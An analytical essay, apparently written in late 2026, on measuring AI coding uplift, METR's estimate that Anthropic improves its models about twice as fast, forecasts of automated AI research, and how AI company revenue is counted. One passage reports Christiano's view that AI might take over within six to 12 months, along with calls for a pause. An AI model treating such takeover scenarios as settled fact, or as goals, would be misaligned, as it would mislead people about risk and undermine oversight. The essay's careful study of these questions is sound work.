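By the same law, if writing code takes 40 of every 100 hours, getting that code instantly makes an engineer only 1.7 times as fast. This fits Greenblatt's guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code. A reader of Greenblatt's essay expected at least 4x, unless the quality of the code had collapsed. But the gain can be smaller without a fall in quality, since AI also lets people add good code that they would not otherwise have bothered to write, such as a web page for browsing the results of an experiment.

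Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. In autumn 2025, when AI was probably writing most of the company's committed code, employees reported that Claude made them only 20–40% faster, as Greenblatt noted for Redwood Research. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In one month, Claude made over 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have made them without Claude. Human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

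Ordinary companies also produce more code with AI without finishing much more work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or never. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests (batches of code that engineers submit for review) by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work hardly rose, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the pieces had become bigger. Instead, reviews took longer and reviewers sent more code back for changes. These are averages over whole firms, including employees who seldom used the tools, so they understate what AI does for an enthusiastic user.

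The share of code written by AI was informative while it was low, but at its current level it is a poor predictor of what comes next. At Anthropic, it rose from almost nothing to 80% in 15 months, which is evidence against the view that good engineers would never trust AI with production code.

### METR's randomized trials

Coding uplift has no such ceiling, but it is much harder to measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the most careful attempt, an experiment METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had each worked on a large, mature open-source project for about five years. The developers listed real tasks on their projects, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they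 could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so using AI to write longer code or split a job into more pieces couldn't improve the result. Several earlier studies were open to this problem because they counted lines of code or pull requests.

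AI made the developers' tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), an uplift of about 0.84x. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warned that the result might not apply to other kinds of work or to later models. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have helped more, and thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three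 months later.

That August, METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR now estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% (an uplift of about 1.2x) and the newcomers' by 4% (about 1.04x). Neither result was statistically significant.

METR thinks both numbers are too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Many developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to agree. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Developers also had trouble recording their time because they often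 did something else while an agent worked.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives extra weight to the developers and kinds of task that gained most, to correct for the missing tasks and people. Even with assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimates a speedup of only about 20%. However, the data don't include people who refused to take part, and they may be the ones who gain most.

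### What programmers report

Surveys of AI companies' own staff give much larger numbers. In early 2026, 16 Anthropic employees reported gains from Claude Opus 4.6 of 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%, or about 2.5x, up from the 20–40% that employees reported in autumn 2025. In April, Anthropic published a geometric mean of about 4x for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with working without AI. The median was also about 4x in a March poll of 130 people on its research teams.

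Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. In a smaller survey, only one of 18 employees thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. The two results are compatible, because an AI that needs constant direction can still save its user a lot of time. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought that if well-informed Anthropic employees were asked how much faster everyone would have to work to make up for losing AI, their answers would be closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

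Estimates of how much AI helps technical workers depend heavily on the question asked. In the largest detailed survey outside the companies, conducted between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, about both the speed and the value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Speed rises more than value because people take on extra jobs that AI makes easy.

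METR doubts even the reported gains in value. Its own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10x or more. METR could inspect the public output of two of these respondents and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey may also have attracted enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

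Rough corrections remove much of the gap between the trials and the surveys. The 1.2x uplift for returning developers excludes the tasks that developers withheld. If those tasks would have taken 40% of their working time without AI, and AI made them five times faster at those, 100 hours of work would take 60/1.2 + 40/5 = 58 hours, an uplift of about 1.7x. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x, but survey answers may be too high. Participants in the first trial thought AI had given them an uplift of 1.25x when it had given them 0.84x, an overstatement by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated by the same factor, their true uplift was about 2.7x.

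Those corrections are based on guesses, but the remaining difference between 1.7x and 2.7x is easy to explain. Mythos was better than anything METR's developers had used, and Anthropic's employees know how to get the most out of it. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x falls within this range.

### Extrapolating uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project uses coding uplift to forecast its Automated Coder milestone. The simplest version of the forecast needs three numbers: the present uplift, how fast it is growing, and the uplift that corresponds to the milestone. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so subtracting one leaves only the help. The wait is then

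months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* accordingly gives May 2028 for the milestone.

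| Present uplift | Doubling time | Months until 20x | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |

Using METR's 1.2x instead of the 4x from Anthropic's survey makes the date about 20 months later. Uncertainty about the milestone matters much less, which is a big advantage over time horizons. The project's full model puts the Automated Coder at 32x, and using that instead of 20x adds less than four months.

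The doubling time deserves the most scrutiny. In the Anthropic surveys alone, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The part above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Greenblatt's estimates of 1.4x in January 2026 and 1.6x at the start of April also imply a doubling about every five months, but they are informed guesses.

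METR's respondents described slower growth. They put the increase in the value of their work at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, which implies that the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. For March 2027 they expected only 2.5x, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, AI would take more than seven years to go from 2x to 20x. Most of these people don't work at leading AI companies, and they may simply have extrapolated in a straight line. But the survey does show that people who use AI at work don't generally assume the model's growth rate.

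The project argues that if employees always exaggerate to the same degree, the surveys can still show the trend. However, the doubling time is calculated from uplift minus one, which makes it very sensitive to the early figures. If true uplift in autumn 2025 was 1.1x instead of 1.25x, the starting value is 0.1 instead of 0.25, and the same later reading implies much faster growth. If uplift was 1x or below, as in METR's first trial, the starting value is zero or negative, so there is no doubling time to calculate.

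A bigger objection is that the last part of the job may be the hardest. A 2x speedup leaves half of the original working time, but a 20x speedup leaves only 5%, so AI has to take over nearly everything that engineers now do, including work that needs judgment or long familiarity with a project. In the 100-hour example, the engineer would have five hours left for reviewing, meetings and design combined. A steady exponential assumes that AI will keep reducing this remainder on schedule. The project's full model goes further and lets growth speed up as more coding tasks are automated.

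*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, which its authors found encouraging. The same forecasters chose the inputs for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. Their overall medians for the Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, with Brendan Halstead's at January 2029.

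### What the rival views predict

The formula also gives values to check along the way:

| Starting point in August 2026 | January 2027 | June 2027 | November 2027 | April 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x, doubling every 5 months | 3x | 5x | 9x | 17x |
| 2x, doubling every 3.5 months | 3.7x | 8.2x | 20x | Above 20x |
| 1.2x, doubling every 5 months | 1.4x | 1.8x | 2.6x | 4.2x |

Only the self-acceleration view has a published model of uplift. The other entries in the next table are rough translations of what proponents of the other views have written.

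| View | Share of code written by AI | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Self-acceleration | Close to 100% at leading companies, with others soon following | About 5x at leading companies by mid-2027 and 20x by 2028 |
| Steady trend | Close to 100% at leading companies | About 3x by mid-2027, with 20x some years later |
| Missing breakthrough | Close to 100% for well-specified software | Levels off at around 2x or 3x, when mostly judgment and learning on the job remain |
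| Slow diffusion | Close to 100% at AI companies, uneven elsewhere for many years | Possibly high inside AI companies, but with small gains in finished software at most firms |

All four views expect AI to write nearly all the code at leading companies, so even if Anthropic reported 99%, that would hardly favour one view over another. Uplift distinguishes them much better. Suppose a believer in self-acceleration gives a 65% chance to an uplift of at least 4x at a leading company in June 2027, a believer in the steady trend gives 20%, and someone who expects a missing breakthrough to matter gives 5%. An uplift that high would then favour self-acceleration over the steady trend by about 3 to 1, and over a missing breakthrough by 13 to 1. A lower uplift would favour the steady trend over self-acceleration by about 2.3 to 1.

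Another quick poll of employees won't measure those ratios reliably. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity at the company, and asking about value instead of speed. It also suggests offering people money to give up AI for a month and then actually taking it away from some of them. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but nobody had to pay. A company would learn much more by withdrawing AI from randomly chosen teams and having outsiders judge the value of everyone's work without knowing which teams had lost AI. But it would lose a lot of work if uplift really is 4x, so the companies with the largest uplift have the strongest reason not to run the test.

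Testing the claim that AI diffuses slowly requires measurements outside the AI companies. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, when many firms had only recently adopted agents. If a repeat of their study in 2028 found that finished work had risen as much as lines of code, companies would have removed the review bottleneck within about two years. The decades-long delays of electrification would then look like a poor guide to software.

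## The pace of AI research inside the leading companies

Faster programming isn't enough to support the self-acceleration view, because a company can speed up its programmers a great deal while its models improve at almost the old rate. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Within a week, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

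### From faster coding to faster progress

Someone who claims that AI is speeding up AI research could mean any of four quantities:

| Quantity | What gets faster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | Programmers' work on software | 10x |
| Engineering speedup | Research engineers' whole job, including running experiments, design and meetings | 2.7x |
| Speedup of research labour | All research work, including deciding what to try and interpreting the results | 1.6x |
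| Pace of AI progress | The improvement of the company's models | 1.13x |

An example with invented numbers shows how a large speedup in programming becomes a smaller speedup in research. Suppose programming takes up 70% of a research engineer's job and AI doesn't help with the rest. By Amdahl's law, making programming 10x as fast then makes the engineer 2.7x as fast. If engineering is 60% of all research work and the other 40% doesn't speed up, research labour as a whole becomes 1.6x as fast.

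AI progress also needs computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, and an AI that writes the code for an experiment in minutes does not shorten the days the experiment may take to run. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments).

If 10x faster programmers make labour 1.6x as fast overall, and compute stays the same, algorithms improve about 1.27x as fast. Companies also improve their models by training them with more compute, which faster researchers don't provide. If better algorithms normally account for half of all progress, the models improve only about 13% faster.

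Greenblatt estimates that engineers working 10x faster might make progress about 70% faster. Under the example's assumptions, the speedup would be only 24%, so he presumably thinks that engineering is a larger part of research or that compute limits it less.

Cotra runs the calculation in the other direction. If better algorithms normally supply a share s of progress, and training compute keeps growing as before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve (1 + s)/s times as fast. That is 3x if s is a half and 2.5x if it is two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI, she uses a range of 2x to 3x, which she squares to get a labour speedup of 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. She therefore arrives at about 10x today.

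People disagree about how strictly compute limits research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a strong view, held by some economists, that faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. In Cotra's model, labour can always make up for scarce compute, but each further unit of compute takes more labour to replace. The self-acceleration view depends on something like Cotra's model being true, because AI can multiply research labour much faster than anyone can build data centres.

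### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

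The main evidence METR could publish is a series of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees got access to them.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
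|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9x (95% confidence interval: 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers, not only Anthropic | 1.4x |
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August risk report | 1.97x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The confidence interval makes the main result look firmer than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later improvement, or that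 Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

METR's overall judgment of 2x therefore depends on other evidence too, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR said the evidence it could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. Most of the team, but not all, agreed on the 2x figure.

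METR then asked how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps" about 80%. That figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's own researchers did not agree on a figure. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another considered hiring the biggest factor. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that a third researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic had redacted.

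AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is close to her estimate of 10x. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and staff have exaggerated in surveys before.

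METR had some protection from pressure. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, it controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it could disclose where redactions mattered. But Anthropic could refuse requests for data, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic also offered a job to one member of METR's team during this period. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These arrangements make deliberate distortion unlikely, but outsiders still can't tell whether METR weighed the hidden evidence correctly.

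### How a 2x pace became a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project wanted to isolate the part of the acceleration that comes from AI, because only that part can feed on itself. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7x. One way to get close to this number is to treat the two causes as multiplying each other, so that AI's 80% share of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same formula shows how much depends on METR's two uncertain inputs:

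| Overall pace | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 50% | AI-driven pace if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.7x | 2.4x |

An AI-driven pace of 1.7x is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches that level in spring 2027. In the project's August forecasts, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz. If the true overall pace is at the low end of METR's range, Greenblatt was about right.

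Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speedup that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
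| Extend the growth in how much speedup each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only the runs in which AI's contribution is 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of this milestone before 2029. Apart from METR's figures, the argument for 2027 needs four further premises.

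AI's contribution has to be growing quickly, because a constant 1.7x would make progress faster but would not keep increasing its pace. As a check, the project also ran its model with an AI-driven pace of 1.2x in May 2026. In that case, the part above 1x rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. If the pace in May was 1.4x instead, the doubling time is more than seven months. The growth rate is less certain than the level because nobody has published a measurement for May as thorough as METR's for October.

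Progress on the index must also bring progress in the skills a researcher needs. This seems to be the weakest premise. AECI measures well-specified tasks, and METR says their connection to broader abilities is uncertain. The project only inferred from the pace of progress that AI already matched a median researcher's taste, and METR's direct test of judgment, the AI-designed evaluations, suggested that it did not. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. A defender can answer that Anthropic already has researchers with good taste, so AI can keep raising the pace by carrying out their ideas, but a Superhuman AI Researcher has to supply the taste itself.

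The February 2027 date also depends on a model that has just failed. Fewer than 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version reached 1.7x by November, and those runs may have unusual settings that also speed up everything afterwards. The project looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Its simpler methods avoid this problem and mostly give dates 5 to 16 months later, but several of them use the same METR result, so they are not independent confirmation.

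Finally, AI research can keep accelerating only if nothing blocks it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. The project's usual condition that there be no deliberate slowdown also matters more now, because Dario Amodei called on the industry in September to slow its improvement of AI.

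### Whether Anthropic was only catching up

The most damaging objection is that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have come from a one-time change that OpenAI had already gone through, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist raises it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing page of short posts. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up then, but they did in late 2025, also by about 2x. For both companies, the scores seem to have followed a roughly straight line before and after the change. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since agents were still too poor in 2024.

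Other evidence supports this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. If Anthropic was catching up, the acceleration should also look smaller across the industry than at Anthropic alone, which fits METR's 1.4x for all developers.

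The replies have some merit, but they are weaker than the AI Futures Project's confidence suggests. METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to October 2026, by which time Anthropic had used much stronger models in its own research. But Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgment. Davidson argues, without relying on those reasons, that if progress doubled without much help from AI, each unit of research effort produces more progress than people thought, which also makes later acceleration more likely. His argument holds only if the gain is permanent, and dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already too high to double again.

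Critics also question whether the slope changed as much as METR estimates. The public models alone could plausibly show a large jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because their scores keep climbing faster than the old trend. dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope, which fits the data quite well and gives an acceleration of 1.63x to 1.69x. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. That would lower the average but make the trend more worrying, because the pace would still be rising.

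The explanations imply different results for 2027. If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should continue along the new straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI labour is now the main cause, Anthropic's line should steepen again, and OpenAI's should soon steepen too, since OpenAI also uses agents heavily.

### How far other forecasters moved

Davidson separates two conclusions that people often draw together. He updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress then keeps accelerating even without more compute. Such an explosion requires a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour means more research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

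The first link now looks much stronger to him, because a moderate rise in index scores brought a large increase in labour. The result is also evidence against the strictest views of compute as a limit, since progress sped up even though compute grew no faster than before. Compute could still become a limit later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the argument. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers can't discover them without larger training runs. He is less convinced of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be, but he expects automated research to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress never accelerates beyond that.

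Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said in November that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon and might take over within six to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano on his podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports both updates and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

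Mowshowitz also complains that people should have made most of these updates months earlier. Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration, and six weeks before METR's report it put the speedup at 1.5x or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He is right that someone who trusted those statements had little left to learn, but an outside group's agreement was new information for anyone who suspected that a company preparing to sell shares to the public might exaggerate. That agreement also made Anthropic's public position look too cautious, if anything. In August the company had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2, but in the private version of the same document it said it was "plausible" that the factor was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models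 from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why this indicator is so informative and so hard to check

AI writing nearly all the code at Anthropic is consistent with all four views, but only the self-acceleration view requires the pace of progress to keep rising. The steady-trend view predicts no large acceleration until AI research is almost fully automated. By Anthropic's count, Claude was leading only about a quarter of the company's AI research in September, so if AI had already made progress 1.7 times as fast, the gains came much earlier than that view predicts. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for neglecting the possibility of such early acceleration in a previous risk report. Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough can accept a single speedup, since AI may do the well-defined parts of research quickly, but should expect the pace to level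 off while people still supply the judgment. Faster research counts least against the slow-diffusion view, because that view concerns what happens outside the laboratory.

METR's result surprised nearly everyone, and the chance that a result is mistaken matters a great deal when all forecasters thought it unlikely. Suppose that before November one forecaster gave an AI-driven pace of at least 1.7x a 10% chance and another gave it 1%. If the measurement were perfect, it would favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1. But if METR would report such a pace 70% of the time when it was real and 2% of the time when it was not, the ratio would drop to about 3.3 to 1. If the false-report rate were 10% instead of 2%, the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1.

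Outsiders can hardly estimate that error rate. They have the public models' scores, which fit a simple jump reasonably well, and METR's description of evidence they can't see. People who know METR's staff and record may reasonably trust its judgment, but a sceptic can't identify where METR went wrong, if it did. For most readers, a ratio of about 3 to 1 in favour of self-acceleration over the steady trend seems fair. That is a substantial update from one report, but too small to support the forecasts of superintelligence within a year.

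### What would let outsiders check the next estimate

Anthropic redacted the evidence to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. Some useful disclosures would reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models:

- the score of every model on each benchmark in the index, including unreleased models, with the date on which employees began using it. Publishing these six months late would protect most secrets and still let outsiders refit the trend.
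- yearly growth in research staff, in compute for experiments and in compute for training, each as a multiple of the year before. These figures would let outsiders test whether hiring or compute explains the acceleration.
- each METR team member's own estimate of the overall pace and of AI's share, written down before the team discusses them. The spread would show how much of the conclusion depends on judgment.

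A second group of auditors could review the evidence that is too sensitive to publish and make their own estimate without seeing METR's. Mowshowitz supports a stronger measure, a congressional subpoena for the full report. Either measure would test METR's reading of the unpublished evidence, although the public would still have to trust whoever reviewed it.

AI's share of the acceleration is the hardest part to determine, because past data can't show how Anthropic would have fared without AI. To measure it, the company could limit some randomly chosen research teams to last year's models for two months, give other teams extra compute for experiments, and compare how much each team's ideas improve small models. The results would show how much AI labour adds and how soon compute becomes the limit. Slowing a few teams for two months is a considerable sacrifice, but Amodei has already asked the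 whole industry to slow down.

Repeating the measurement would be cheaper, and other companies should go through it too. A single comparison of two periods can't distinguish a one-time change from growing acceleration. A third period can, provided the benchmarks still work. METR warns that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, and even the title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues says that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. A suitable question for the third period would be:

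> Will Anthropic's models improve at least three times as fast between October 2026 and September 2027 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025? An outside organisation with access to the scores of unreleased models estimates both rates, using benchmarks and a method that it publishes before 1 April 2027. The question resolves Yes if its central estimate of the ratio between the later rate and the earlier one is 3.0 or higher, and No if lower. If no organisation publishes such an estimate by 31 March 2028, the question is void.

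The question leaves out AI's contribution, so nobody has to estimate it. A late switch to reinforcement learning could explain one doubling of the pace but is unlikely to explain another large increase. Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 might put the probability of a Yes at 75%, while someone who expects the present rate to continue might put it at 15%. A Yes would then favour self-acceleration over the steady trend by 5 to 1, and a No would favour the steady trend by more than 3 to 1.

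## Revenue of AI companies

Outsiders can read Anthropic's revenue in public filings, but they can't see most of the evidence on how fast it is improving its models. Revenue is also better evidence of real use than a benchmark score, because customers rarely keep paying for a product that doesn't help them. New figures come out every month or two, and revenue, unlike a benchmark score, has no maximum. The AI Futures Project uses revenue to estimate when its Automated Coder will arrive. But people count revenue in several ways, and whether a prediction came true can depend on which one is used.

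### How $70 billion became $50 billion

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion and attributed the difference to how sales through partners are counted. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure restated OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

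Suppose a forecasting site had asked whether OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $60 billion in September 2026. A judge relying on press reports would have ruled Yes in September and No in October. The answer would still be Yes by Anthropic's method.

The correction matters less to someone extrapolating a trend. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. At that rate, growing from $50 billion to $70 billion takes about two and a half months.

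Annualized revenue depends on which period a company scales up. The usual method is to multiply the latest month by twelve, but a company can also use a quarter or even a single day, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Anthropic annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, using internal data that no outsider has verified. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives both that annualized figure and Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of the year, $33.2 billion. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their October level until the end of December, its revenue for 2026 would be about $53 billion, so "Anthropic's 2026 revenue" could mean either that amount or the annualized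 $81 billion.

A question about actual quarterly revenue avoids most of this trouble:

> Will Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of at least $125 billion in the fourth quarter of 2027? Revenue means what each company reports for those three months under American accounting rules, less anything it received from the other. If either company no longer counts partner sales as it did in 2026, only a figure adjusted to its 2026 method counts. If OpenAI is still private, the question uses the latest figure that at least two of Reuters, the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal have reported by 31 March 2028. If either company's figure is missing on that date, the question is void.

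The two companies would still count partner sales differently, but each would count them the same way as before, so the total would show real growth. Because the total includes both companies, a customer who switches from one to the other doesn't affect the answer much.

### What forecasters predicted

*AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI reached about $20 billion (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Most forecasters underestimated revenue, and those in one survey expected only about half of the combined revenue that AI companies reached.

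The scenario was less accurate on related quantities. It had the leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario predicted, and this speedup is much closer to what the scenario is about.

For 2026, *AI 2027* gives the leading company $55 billion. Whether that prediction has come true depends on how one reads it:

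| Reading | Latest figure | Has it reached $55 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company, annualized | Anthropic: $81 billion at the end of October | Yes |
| Leading company, calendar year | Anthropic: $33.2 billion in nine months | Only if the fourth quarter brings $21.8 billion, 28% more than the third |
| OpenAI, annualized, by its own method | About $50 billion at the end of November | Not yet |
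| OpenAI, annualized, by Anthropic's method | About $70 billion in September | Yes |

OpenAI was the leading company when the scenario came out. In December 2025, Dario Amodei said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, according to Fortune (2026). By each company's own accounting, Anthropic's revenue did pass OpenAI's, by a wide margin. On a like-for-like basis, the two were almost level in the third quarter, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion. Anthropic has probably pulled ahead since then.

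In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance and expected AI companies' combined annualized revenue to be around $100 billion at the start of May 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level by September 2026, at least seven months early. His forecasts show how loosely revenue and AGI dates are connected, since he expected very high revenue by spring 2027 even though he thought powerful AI was very unlikely by early that year.

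### The slowdown in the second half of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Company | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic | $47 billion |
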